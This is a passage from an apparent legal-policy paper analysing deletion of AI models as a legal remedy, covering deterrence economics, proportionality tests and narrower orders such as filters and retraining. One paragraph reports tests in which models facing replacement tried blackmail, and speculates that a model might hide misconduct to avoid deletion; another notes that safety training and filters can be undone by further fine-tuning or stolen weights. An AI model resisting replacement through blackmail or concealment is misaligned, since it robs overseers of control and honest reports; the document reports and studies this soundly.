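New powers to order withdrawal would help more with some types of harm than others. In Perez's incidents where a stop was possible but nobody made one, robot and vehicle cases mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. The proposals in Washington and Sacramento are aimed mainly at catastrophes and runaway models, so they would provide little of that missing authority.

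## Judging whether the threat of losing a model deters harm

Even where an authority can take a model away, the threat deters only if companies expect to lose enough to change how they act beforehand. Economists have a standard rule for how large the penalty should be. Gary Becker worked out the basic idea in a 1968 article on crime, and the legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later applied it to punitive damages. In Lemley and Casey's version, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection should equal the harm, so if a company causes harm H and has a chance p of getting caught and having to pay, the right penalty is H/p.

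Suppose a faulty model does $50 million of harm, and its developer has a 25% chance of getting caught. A $50 million fine would cost the developer only $12.5 million on average, so it could ignore three-quarters of the harm. The right penalty is $200 million, because the developer would then pay $50 million on average, which equals the harm.

A court can set a fine at $200 million, but the cost of losing a model depends on the company's business. If retraining costs $60 million and takes three months, the company loses $60 million plus whatever the model would have earned in that time.

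| Sanction | Cost to the company if it gets caught | Average cost at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine set by the rule | $200 million | $50 million |
| Deletion, model earning $20 million a month | $60 million + 3 × $20 million = $120 million | $30 million |
| Deletion, model earning $200 million a month | $60 million + 3 × $200 million = $660 million | $165 million |
| Deletion, model retired before judgment | $0 | $0 |

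If a $40 million safety test would have prevented the harm, the company should have run it. A company facing an average loss of $30 million would skip the test. A company facing an average loss of $165 million would run it, but would also pay $150 million for a test that prevents only $50 million of harm. A court can add to a sanction that is too weak. If the smaller company also had to pay $50 million in damages and a $30 million fine, its total loss would reach $200 million. But a court can't delete part of a $660 million model to reduce the loss.

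These verdicts depend heavily on the assumed 25% chance of getting caught. Losing $120 million would be about right if the chance were 42%, and losing $660 million would be right if it were under 8%. Lemley and Casey doubt that anyone can estimate this chance well for a new technology. A car crash makes the news, but a parole algorithm that treats black prisoners worse may go unnoticed for years, and its maker has reason to hide this. The chance may also shrink as the penalty grows. Lemley and Casey cite Polinsky and Shavell's warning that high sanctions can make juries less willing to convict and wrongdoers more determined to hide. A judge may likewise hesitate to find against a company if millions of people would lose a model they use.

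### When the model retires before the judgment

A model's owner loses little by deleting it once a newer one has replaced it, and lawsuits usually take longer than that replacement. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5 in August 2025. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over GPT-4o later that month. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites six more suits filed against OpenAI that November and December over suicides and killings. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by February 2026, before a court had decided any of these cases.

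Other cases have taken a similar amount of time. Getty began its London case against Stability AI in January 2023 and got a judgment in November 2025, more than three years after Stable Diffusion's release. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI lasted over a year and settled without a trial. Companies now often replace their leading model sooner than that, so a deletion order at the end of an ordinary lawsuit will usually reach a model with little commercial value left. Some old models are exceptions because they still run inside other products. An order that also covered the model's descendants would cost the company more.

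Retiring a model before judgment can turn an excessive threat into a weak one. If the model earning $200 million a month has a one-in-five chance of still being in service at judgment, the average loss falls from $165 million to $33 million, which is less than the harm. The company can also lower those odds by replacing the model sooner once somebody sues.

Regulators can act while the model is still valuable. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 came three days after Fable 5's release. But so soon after a release there is usually little evidence of harm, and a company that expects officials to act anyway may conclude that being careful won't protect it.

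### The case for taking the model anyway

Supporters of deletion can fairly reply that a company may come out ahead even after paying a fine. *Position* makes this argument about models built on unlawful data, but it is weaker when the complaint is about how a model is used. Lemley and Casey point out that when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, its maker probably made no profit from the collision, and nobody wants the maker to give up everything it earned from the car's driving. They think taking away profits makes more sense for conduct the law wants to stop altogether.

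Taking back the gain also isn't enough to deter companies if they often escape the penalty. A company that saves $40 million by skipping a safety test, with a 25% chance of having to repay it, still gains $30 million on average. Deletion can deter such a company only if the model is worth much more than the saving.

Deletion also lets the court avoid putting a dollar value on the harm. Wilf-Townsend notes that setting a fine is hard when the harm has no obvious price and the misconduct is part of a lucrative business. Avoiding that calculation is an advantage in privacy cases, where judges often refuse to value the loss and the victims may get nothing. But the order still costs the company money, even if the court never calculates how much. In the example above, two companies that each caused $50 million of harm would lose $120 million and $660 million.

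A third argument is that large companies treat fines as a business expense. Rohit Chopra, a former FTC commissioner, wrote that repeat offending is "calculated as the cost of doing business", in a passage Wilf-Townsend quotes. Facebook repeatedly broke its privacy promises, including while it was under an FTC order, before it agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019.

Under the economists' rule, though, there is nothing wrong with a company treating a fine as a cost if the fine is large enough, but many fines are too small. California's SB 53, for example, limits fines to $1 million, far below $200 million. Low limits are a better argument for raising the limits than for deletion, but if a legislature won't raise them, deletion may be the only sanction that large companies take seriously.

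### When the company cannot pay

Fines are a weak deterrent when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costing $10 million would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. A $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5%, and a $200 million one to 0.1%.

Moving from the basic programme to the $50 million one costs an extra $40 million and prevents $1 billion of harm on average, so the developer should do it. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves it $25 million on average, which is less than the extra cost. If it were liable for all harm regardless of fault, it would stop at the basic programme.

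Deletion usually doesn't fill this gap, because a bankrupt company loses its model anyway when its creditors can sell it. Bankruptcy caps the company's loss at what it has, much as noxal surrender capped a Roman master's loss. Suppose the company has $10 million in cash and a model that would fetch $20 million at auction. Victims with a $200 million judgment would collect $30 million. If the court had the model deleted first, they would collect only $10 million, and the company would still lose everything.

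Deletion adds some deterrence if the founders plan to buy the model back cheaply from the bankrupt company and start again. A court could prevent that by ordering the weights deleted or by barring the founders from buying them. Barring the founders would still allow a sale to someone else, which could raise money for the victims.

The period before judgment is also dangerous. A company that expects ruin has little more to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A company about to lose its model also has a strong incentive to sell as much access as it can before the model is deleted. A court that intends to order deletion should probably restrict the model's use while the case is pending.

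Ramakrishnan prefers liability for negligence to liability without fault, partly because a company that could never pay for a disaster has a reason to take more care if careful companies can escape liability. Limiting deletion to careless companies would have a similar benefit, and it would also reduce the over-deterrence in the table. The company facing a $660 million loss could avoid the threat by running the $40 million test, so it would have less reason to run the $150 million one. But courts make mistakes, so some companies would still take excessive precautions or not release useful models at all.

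### When the order hits the wrong company

A penalty deters only if the company that bears it could have prevented the harm. Suppose the hospital's triage system fails because of the hospital's own instructions, which it could have tested for $20,000. Deleting the underlying model would cost the developer $120 million, while the hospital would spend a few weeks finding another supplier. The hospital would still have little reason to test its instructions, and the developer may never have seen them.

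The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Calero-Toledo*, the case of the leased yacht, suggests a reply. If a developer might lose its model over what a customer does, it will choose its customers more carefully, and it may require them to accept testing or cover its losses. That could work with ten large customers. A developer with 10,000 business customers, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per year of triggering a deletion order, would expect about one order a year. It could not supervise them all, and it would probably stop serving hospitals.

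The developer is the right target when the fault lies in the model. It may also be the only party with money. Lemley and Casey expect that the owners and users of AI systems will increasingly be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and that this will push courts to hold manufacturers liable. That is a good reason to make the developer pay damages, but it doesn't justify taking away its model as well.

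An order can also reach too far, affecting customers who own their copies and had no part in the case. Lemley and Casey think a court can usually order a company to stop selling or supporting a product. They are much more doubtful about using a software update to disable products that belong to other people, who never had a chance to object.

### Lost value and inflated settlements

A $120 million fine should deter a company about as much as a deletion order that costs it $120 million. The fine provides money for the victims or the state and lets people keep using the model, whereas deletion destroys the model and raises no money. Wilf-Townsend thinks this loss matters less in private lawsuits, because a company that values its model can pay the plaintiff not to enforce the order. A regulator can't easily make the same deal, because it would appear to be selling permission to break the law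 and doesn't know how much the victims mind the model still existing.

The bargaining that saves the model also gives plaintiffs a great deal of leverage. Suppose someone with a $2 million claim has a 2% chance of getting a court to delete the model that earns $200 million a month. The company's expected loss from the threat is $13.2 million, more than six times the claim, so it would be sensible to pay several million dollars to settle. Settling with one plaintiff doesn't stop the next from making the same threat.

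Wilf-Townsend calls this a "tax on a model developer's continued existence" and expects it to encourage weak claims. The argument concerns the data-based "no bad bytes" rule. A company facing that rule might never build large models, even if they would benefit society. Use-based claims are somewhat less open to this abuse, because the plaintiff would have to show that the model did harm. But the settlement would still depend on the model's value to the company, and only loosely on the plaintiff's loss.

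Where ordinary damages are far too low, higher settlements may bring the company closer to paying for the harm it does. But settling early can keep useful evidence out of court. The suits over GPT-4o include allegations that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat a Google launch. OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly. The public is more likely to find out who is right if the cases continue than if OpenAI pays to end them.

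### Why companies might stop reporting incidents

The most worrying side effect is that companies may stop looking for problems. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary liability already discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks. A careful internal study can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but it can also be evidence that the company knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. This also happens with drugs and chemicals, but it matters more for AI because most of the people and information needed to understand the risks are inside the companies that build the models.

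The threat of deletion would strengthen a developer's incentive to hide faults. Suppose the developer of the $660 million model discovers a fault that nobody outside has noticed. If it keeps quiet, it has a 25% chance of losing the model, an expected loss of $165 million. If reporting the fault makes deletion certain, reporting would cost it $660 million, or $495 million more than silence. With a $200 million fine instead of deletion and the same odds, the difference would be $150 million.

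Cruise's incomplete and false crash reports are a partial example. A company that could lose its California permits clearly has a motive to disclose less, though the reports don't prove that Cruise was afraid of losing them.

Lower penalties for companies that come forward would help. If a company that reported its own fault paid only for the $50 million of harm, reporting would cost it no more than the average cost of staying silent under the $200 million fine. A court can't reduce deletion in the same way, but a statute could protect companies from punitive deletion if they report promptly and cooperate. The protection should not prevent an authority from taking a dangerous model out of use while it is being fixed.

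Ramakrishnan suggests instead that a company found liable for harm should owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong. That seems right, at least for faults that only the developer is in a position to find.

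### Punishing the machine

So far the threat has been aimed at people and companies, but some scholars have considered punishing the AI itself. Police have already had to deal with something like this. In 2015 an art project gave a piece of software $100 a week in bitcoin to spend on an online marketplace, and it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the software and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

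In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human has behaved criminally. They accept that current systems won't respond to criminal penalties. But destroying an AI would deprive its developers, owners and users of the money it makes, which might encourage them to build and use such systems more carefully.

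That may be true, but it doesn't depend on the machine's guilt, since a civil order against the owner would threaten the same people with the same loss. The argument is also in some tension with these cases, because nobody behaved criminally and the harm may have been impossible to foresee. Developers could still respond by monitoring their systems more closely, but they might build fewer of them instead.

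A conviction might also give victims some satisfaction and show that the law takes their injuries seriously. Abbott and Sarch don't dismiss this benefit, but they worry that satisfying a public demand for revenge would increase that demand. Convicting an AI would also require treating it as a legal person and inventing an equivalent of a guilty mind, and they fear that rights for AI systems would gradually follow. They prefer modest changes to the law. A designated person could be responsible for each system, or a small tax on AI could pay for a compensation fund, as a tax on vaccines does for vaccine injuries in the United States.

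The "robot death penalty" that Lemley and Casey describe is mostly a means of prevention. They would shut down a system that causes unjustified harm nobody can stop, either because nobody understands how the system works or because the harm is inseparable from the way it operates. They want this to be rare because a shutdown also destroys whatever the system did well. They also see no logic in destroying one robot while others keep running the same code, unless its own hardware is faulty. Someone who wanted revenge on the particular robot that hurt them might disagree, so this case helps distinguish revenge from prevention.

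On one view, a robot will respond to a legal penalty only if it is programmed to treat the penalty as something to avoid. Newer language models complicate this because they can read about a threat and act on it without being programmed to, though they may not respond as a court wants. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers faced replacement in a fictional company and often tried blackmail to prevent it. A model that tried to avoid deletion might behave better, or it might get better at hiding what it had done.

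### Evidence from recalls and corporate sanctions

No published study appears to have measured whether the threat of model deletion makes companies more careful. The FTC's few deletion orders, mostly against weak companies, can't settle the question. A proper test would compare companies that faced the threat with similar ones that did not, and look at what they did before anyone got hurt.

Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick, who reports that several studies found that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they have to pay. One work Fitzpatrick cites, a 1993 study of corporate fraud by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, used share prices, which can show how much investors thought a scandal would cost the company but not whether other companies became more honest. If reputational damage is the main deterrent, a public finding that a model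 was unsafe might deter nearly as well as deletion. Lemley and Casey are less hopeful about public pressure, because customers often can't see enough of an AI system to know when it has misbehaved.

Recalls are a closer comparison, since they also take a product out of use. In a 1985 study of drug and car recalls, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall. Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little sign of such losses. Both studies measured the cost to the company, and neither shows that the threat of a recall led to safer products. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that private lawsuits helped to start some car recalls, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had investigated the defects.

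Volkswagen's case shows the risk of relying on the size of the penalty to deter harm. The company cheated on diesel emissions tests for about a decade before the scandal cost it some $25 billion. Lemley and Casey note that conspiracies like this often collapse because so many people know about them, and that fewer people may need to know a robotics company's secret. Better detection would reduce the need for extreme penalties. If outside audits raised the chance of catching the developer in the first example from 25% to 50%, the right penalty would fall from $200 million to $100 million, and losing the $120 million model would be slightly more than enough.

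## Judging whether deletion is proportionate

Deleting a model can hurt a company and its customers far more than the wrong justifies, even if the threat of deletion deters harm. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's "no bad bytes" rule risks this result because it requires deletion however little the unlawful data contributed to the model. That was defensible against Cambridge Analytica, whose models probably owed most of their value to the data it took. But the same rule would require deleting a large language model over a single 500-word blog post.

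### The Shakespeare calculation

Wilf-Townsend uses Shakespeare to show how small one contribution to a model's training data can be. Shakespeare's complete works run to 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 13 trillion tokens.

1,180,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000009, or 0.000009%

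The FTC's rule compares a company's position only with one in which it never built a model. If training on Shakespeare's plays had been unlawful, the rule would have required OpenAI to delete GPT-4, even though a version trained without the plays would have written code and translated documents about as well. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) argues that the right comparison is often a model trained without the unlawfully used data.

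The percentage can mislead, though, because it measures the data's share of the tokens, not its share of the value. Lee gives the example of CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, which runs on a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned (trained further) on more than 30,000 legal questions. At 400 tokens each, those questions would equal about 0.00009% of GPT-4's training data, but they probably account for much of what lawyers pay for. The percentage also depends on who is suing. If a million writers sued together, each with as much work in the data as Shakespeare, their share would be 9%. Wilf-Townsend accepts that many small claims can add up and thinks group lawsuits are the best way to handle them.

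### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend would replace the rule with a test that a judge or agency applies in stages. Suppose a company has a photo-search model worth $40 million, and 5% of its training photos came from a broker that had no right to sell them.

The judge first estimates the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. Rough figures are enough. If a $40 million model would have been worth $38 million without the broker's photos, the photos account for $2 million, or 5%. If they had supplied most of the value, deletion would usually be appropriate, and the judge could stop there.

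The company's behaviour may still justify deletion when the share is small. Wilf-Townsend points to the Alexa case, in which Amazon allegedly found several times that location data had not been deleted and each time failed to fix the problem. A photo-search company that relied in good faith on the broker's written assurances would be much less culpable.

The judge then compares the hardship on each side. Wilf-Townsend borrows from cases about buildings that stand partly on a neighbour's land. Courts start out favouring removal, so even a builder who made an honest mistake has to show a serious imbalance. If that builder took only a small strip and demolition would be expensive, courts usually let the building stay and make the builder pay for the land. They are far less forgiving of a builder who knew the land belonged to someone else. Spending $15 million on retraining to undo a $2 million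 wrong looks like demolishing a building over a few inches of land. But if the photos were medical images of identifiable patients, and users could get the model to reproduce them, the patients' continuing loss of privacy might well justify the expense.

Finally, the judge asks whether a less burdensome order would work, such as a payment or a filter. Deletion may occasionally be preferable for its simplicity, since a court that orders a filter has to supervise it.

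In the Jotwell review, Kaminski objects that valuing the data's share could undo much of the benefit of deletion, which was attractive partly because it required no calculation. That is a fair criticism, but the judge only has to distinguish a share of about 5% from one of about 80%. The hard cases will be ones like CoCounsel, where a small specialised dataset is added to a huge general one.

### What American law would require

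An American judge would consider many of the same things under the ordinary test for a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court set it out in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case in the judgments database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency. The plaintiff must show four things:

1. It has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired.
2. Money would not compensate for it adequately.
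3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's practice of granting injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three colleagues, added that damages may be enough when the invention is a small component of a product and the patent owner is using the threat of an injunction as leverage. This reasoning fits a claim over a small part of the training data very well, but it fits use-based claims less well, because someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm is not negotiating a licence fee. Wilf-Townsend also notes that the FTC does not have to prove irreparable injury, so its cases would depend mainly on the balance of hardships and the public interest.

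The Constitution may set a further limit. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and in *Austin v. United States* (1993) the Supreme Court held that a civil forfeiture counts as a fine if it is even partly a punishment. *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) set the test for "excessive". Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. Taking the money abroad was legal, he had obtained it lawfully, and he owed it to a creditor. The Court held that forfeiting all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. It compared the forfeiture with the harm, which was slight, and with the $5,000 maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines, although the statute allowed $250,000. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), which concerned the forfeiture of a drug offender's $42,000 Land Rover, applied the ban to the states.

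If deletion counts as a fine, a company could point out that a $100 million model is worth 100 times the largest fine for a violation of California's SB 53. The government would reply that a model involved in several deaths has done much more harm than a failure to report cash.

It is doubtful that deletion counts as a fine. The Court in *Bajakajian* described a fine as a payment to the government, in cash or in kind, as punishment for an offence. Surrendering the weights to the state would fit that description, but the government receives nothing when they are deleted. The company's best answer is that it loses the same either way, and that the government shouldn't escape the ban on excessive fines by destroying property instead of keeping it. That argument seems right in principle but is untested. An order that serves only to prevent harm may fall outside the ban. If the judge says the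 order should also deter other companies, it looks more like a fine, because the Court in *Bajakajian* treated deterrence as a goal of punishment. A deletion order won by a private plaintiff probably isn't a fine in any case, since the Court held in 1989 that the ban doesn't cover damages in a lawsuit between private parties.

The U.S. Supreme Court is also about to reconsider how judges measure the seriousness of an offence. Fortune (2026) reports that Alaska wants to take bush pilot Kenneth Jouppi's $95,000 plane because a passenger was carrying six beers to a village that bans alcohol. Police also found three cases of beer, and Jouppi denied knowing about the six-pack, according to Bomboy's *A new Eighth Amendment controversy heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). The Alaska Supreme Court (2025) held that taking the plane was a fine, but not a grossly disproportional one. In July, the justices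 agreed to hear *Jouppi v. Alaska* (2026) and decide whether courts may judge an offence purely in the abstract or should look at what the particular owner did. The answer could matter a great deal to a developer who tested its medical software carefully but missed one fault, because selling unsafe medical software is a serious wrong in the abstract.

### The European test

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. This means it must be capable of achieving its aim, it must be the least burdensome measure that would work, and its burden must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court of Justice gave a standard version of this test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about the ban on using certain hormones in farm animals.

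In the example of the hospital's triage tool, deleting the model is suitable because a deleted model can't delay anyone's referral. But deletion isn't necessary if recalling the tool from hospitals would stop the delays just as well. An authority would need some further reason to destroy the weights, such as evidence that the company had already put the tool back into use after an earlier recall. It would have to weigh the benefit of deletion against the burden only if it had such a reason.

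Most deletion orders would probably fail at the necessity stage. American courts have a similar rule that an injunction should be no broader than the violation requires, but they don't always treat it as a separate step. A European company challenging a deletion order could still lose. In *Fedesa* the court upheld the hormone ban, and EU judges often give public authorities considerable discretion on technical questions.

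### Why harm in use needs a different measure

The first stage of Wilf-Townsend's test doesn't work for use-based deletion. If a developer trained its model entirely on lawful data, the unlawful share of the data is zero, no matter how many people the model harms. The judge needs to know how much of the harm would continue after the best available repair or restriction.

Suppose a model harms 100 people a year, and a repair would reduce that to 20. Deleting the model would protect at most 20 more people a year than repairing it, and fewer if people switched to a replacement that also harmed some of them.

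Some of the harm may come from how people use the model. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but most of the stores that used face recognition were in other areas. Staff also sometimes took harsher action than the system recommended. Lee points out that even a perfectly accurate and unbiased system would not have fixed either problem. A court should not count such harm in favor of deleting a model, because the company could stop it by changing its conduct.

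### A hiring screener that discriminates in every use

A hypothetical company sells software that screens 200,000 job applications a year, half of them from women. The software passes 30% of the men but only 20% of equally qualified women, so 10,000 women a year lose a chance at an interview. The gap appears at every employer that uses the software. Removing words that reveal an applicant's sex narrows the gap to eight percentage points, or 8,000 women. If nothing else works, 80% of the harm will continue for as long as the model is used.

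Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental résumé screener that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Its engineers could neutralise particular terms, but they could not be sure the software wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned it. Lee thinks use-based deletion would have been appropriate in this case. A lower pass mark for women would close the gap arithmetically, but US civil-rights law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by sex.

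Suppose the invented screener is worth $3 million and replacing it would cost employers $1 million a year. If each lost chance is valued at only $1,000, the remaining harm is $8 million a year. If the replacements had a five-point gap, removing the screener would still spare 3,000 women a year, a benefit of $3 million at the same value per lost chance.

Every test except the one based on data weighs against keeping the screener. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so few will claim damages, and the company's main hardship is losing a product it can't lawfully sell. Withdrawing the screener would stop the discrimination, but deleting it also makes it harder for the company to sell it again under another name. That benefit is modest, but it probably justifies deletion when the model has no lawful use, provided the court first secures the evidence applicants need for their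 claims.

### A general model that rarely does grave harm

Suppose a chatbot has 10 billion conversations a year and makes a mental-health crisis much worse in one out of every 100 million, gravely harming 100 people a year. That is 0.000001% of its conversations, a ninth of Shakespeare's share of GPT-4's training data. Shakespeare's tiny share was a good reason not to delete GPT-4 over his work, but the low percentage of harmful conversations doesn't make the harm to those 100 people less grave.

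The best order depends on how well a safeguard would work and where users would go if they lost the chatbot.

| Order | Assumption | People gravely harmed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing changes | 100 |
| Strong safeguard | It prevents 80% of cases | 20 |
| Weak safeguard | It prevents 30% of cases | 70 |
| Withdrawal or deletion | Users move to a rival with half the rate of harm | 50 |
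| Withdrawal or deletion | Users move to a rival with a tenth of the rate | 10 |

With an ordinary rival, withdrawing the chatbot would leave 30 more people harmed than the strong safeguard would. With a very safe rival, withdrawal would prevent harm to ten more people than the safeguard, and the court would have to weigh that benefit against the loss to everyone who relies on the chatbot for something else. The court should probably order the safeguard and keep withdrawal as a fallback in case the safeguard turns out to be weak. Deletion does no better than withdrawal in any row.

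Real figures would be much less certain because the court doesn't have the developer's records of the conversations. The court also hears from victims and their families, but generally not from people whom the chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

Deletion is easier to justify if a single conversation could lead to mass deaths. Suppose that in one conversation out of every 100 billion, the model gives decisive help with an attack that kills 10,000 people. At 10 billion conversations a year, that averages one attack every ten years, or 1,000 deaths a year. Most years would pass without any deaths, so a court that waited for victims would act too late. Kaminski reports that Lee, who is sceptical of the remedy in most cases, accepts that it may be justified when the potential harm is great enough. Deletion also has a clear advantage over withdrawal here, because a thief could use weights that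 the company had only stopped running.

### Customers and services that depend on the model

Companies that have done nothing wrong often build their products on someone else's model, and they may not know of one another. Lee calls this the algorithmic supply chain. One language model might power both a biased résumé screener and a harmless email summariser, and deleting it would disable both. Lee contrasts such a deletion with the recall of Takata's defective airbags, which covered only car models linked to the pattern of failures and expanded as more evidence emerged.

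A judge who compared only the developer's loss with the victims' would miss the cost to others who depend on the model, which could exceed the cost of training it. It can be hard to find out who they are, and engineers sometimes turn a shared service off briefly to see who complains (a "scream test"). The cost also varies widely. A customer that has only written instructions for the model can usually move them to another one, while a customer that has fine-tuned it may have to do that work again. If 9,000 customers would each spend $5,000 on switching and 1,000 would each spend $200,000, the total is $245 million, more than twice the cost of training a $100 million model.

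OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a scream test, which means switching a system off to see who complains. When it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Some users complained that this had disrupted their work, and others grieved for a model they had come to see as a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. Businesses that used GPT-4o through their own software never lost access during this period. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that was still probably hundreds of thousands of people.

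This evidence is awkward for a court because Adam Raine's parents allege that the same model encouraged their son's emotional dependence on it. Some of the attachment that users mourned may have been part of the danger. Their distress was real, and it is a good reason to give notice and shut the model down gradually where the danger allows, but a weaker reason to leave a harmful model running indefinitely.

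### The case for a severe remedy

Supporters of deletion can object that counting customers' losses shields the biggest developers. A developer with many business customers would have a stronger argument for keeping its model than a small company with the same fault and few customers. The FTC's record gives this objection some support, since Google, Facebook and Amazon all kept their models. Giving customers 90 days to switch before the model is deleted would protect them without sparing the developer, but only if the model is safe enough to run for that long.

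Some supporters see deletion's severity as an advantage. Wilf-Townsend cites Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters, who argue that strict, punitive enforcement helps offset technology companies' advantages over regulators in power and information. That imbalance is real, but it would also justify larger fines and compulsory access to company records, and a court can adjust both to fit the wrong.

The difficulty of measuring harm is a better argument. Roberts thinks it makes the dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI a good test for bold remedies, and discusses a useful precedent, *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which a former CIA officer had published a book without the agency's clearance. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, and it didn't have to prove any financial loss. The Supreme Court still let it take his royalties.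 But Roberts notes that the order covered only money attributable to the breach. *Snepp* therefore supports a strong remedy without proof of the victim's loss, but not one that ignores how much the wrongdoer gained.

Courts could meet much of the objection by shifting the burden of proof. Once victims have shown a pattern of serious harm, the court could presume that the harm is inseparable from the model unless the developer proves otherwise. The chatbot's developer might get 60 days to show that its safeguard prevents 80% of cases, with the model restricted in the meantime and withdrawn if the developer fails. The developer has the conversations and can run the tests, so this is fairer than asking a bereaved family for proof. Developers would also have a reason to keep good safety records, because without them they would struggle to rebut the presumption.

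## Choosing a narrower order

A judge who decides that deletion isn't necessary still has to stop the harm. A narrower order can restrict who uses the model, block certain answers, or require the developer to change the weights or train new ones. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing the influence of training data and suppressing unwanted outputs, and warn that neither guarantees the other. Suppression is often enough for a hosted model, because the developer can keep it in place. If outsiders might get the weights, the judge also needs to consider what the model has learned, because they could remove the suppression.

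### Limits on users and uses

If a model does harm in one setting, the simplest order bans it from that setting, like the ban on face recognition in Rite Aid's stores. A court could bar the developer of the hospital's triage model from offering it for sorting patients but let hospitals keep using it to draft letters. If the model earns $10 million a month and triage brings in 2% of that, the ban costs the developer $200,000 a month, while a full withdrawal costs it $10 million.

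These limits work only if the company can tell who is using the model and what for. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in June 2026, so an order about foreigners led to everyone losing access to two models. A developer may also be unable to tell that a hospital with a general-purpose account has started sorting referrals again, so it would often be easier to bind the hospital. Bogen and colleagues add that no change to a model can fully prevent people from putting innocent-looking outputs to harmful uses.

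### Filters and further training

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it judges harmful. A developer can add one quickly and remove it if it turns out to be a mistake. The new filter that Anthropic trained in June helped end the suspension within three weeks.

Filters are less attractive when the harm is rare. The chatbot in the previous section gravely harmed 100 people a year, over 10 billion conversations. A filter that stops 80 of those cases and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of the other conversations would interrupt 10 million harmless ones. Some of those would be with people who needed help, so the court should ask for the filter's false alarm rate as well as its success rate.

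A filter also leaves the weights unchanged, as Yoon, Jun and No point out in *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning" that shares its main title with the copyright paper discussed earlier. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

The developer can instead train the model further, for example by rewarding it for refusing certain requests. The order then has to define the behavior. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must "forget" bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or much ordinary chemistry as well. That is a policy choice, and a court shouldn't leave it to the developer's engineers.

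The effects of further training can also wear off. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous requests scramble its internal processing. It worked well in direct tests, but the protection quickly failed when the researchers trained the models a little more on harmless encyclopedia text. A business that adapts a repaired model to its own records might therefore undo the repair by accident, so the order should require new tests after every significant change to the model.

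### Retraining without the offending data

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, classifies the ways to remove the effects of data from a model according to when the developer has to act. After a complaint, the developer can retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the data, but training in separable parts has to start before anyone complains.

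Two other methods are meant to avoid the problem from the start. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no small part of the data has much influence on the model. Dataset emulation replaces the original data with synthetic imitations. It worked badly in 2023, when a flower classifier trained on imitations was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on real photographs.

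Achille and colleagues also distinguish methods that guarantee a model retains nothing from the offending data from methods that only make this probable. Retraining guarantees it, because the developer takes the data out of the training set, discards the old weights and runs the whole training process again. The guarantee holds only if the developer has found every copy of the data, which is difficult in a collection of billions of documents. Retraining is also expensive, and the new model may behave differently enough to break software that customers built around the old one.

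The guarantee covers the training data but not the outputs. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It could still generate something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World under those licences.

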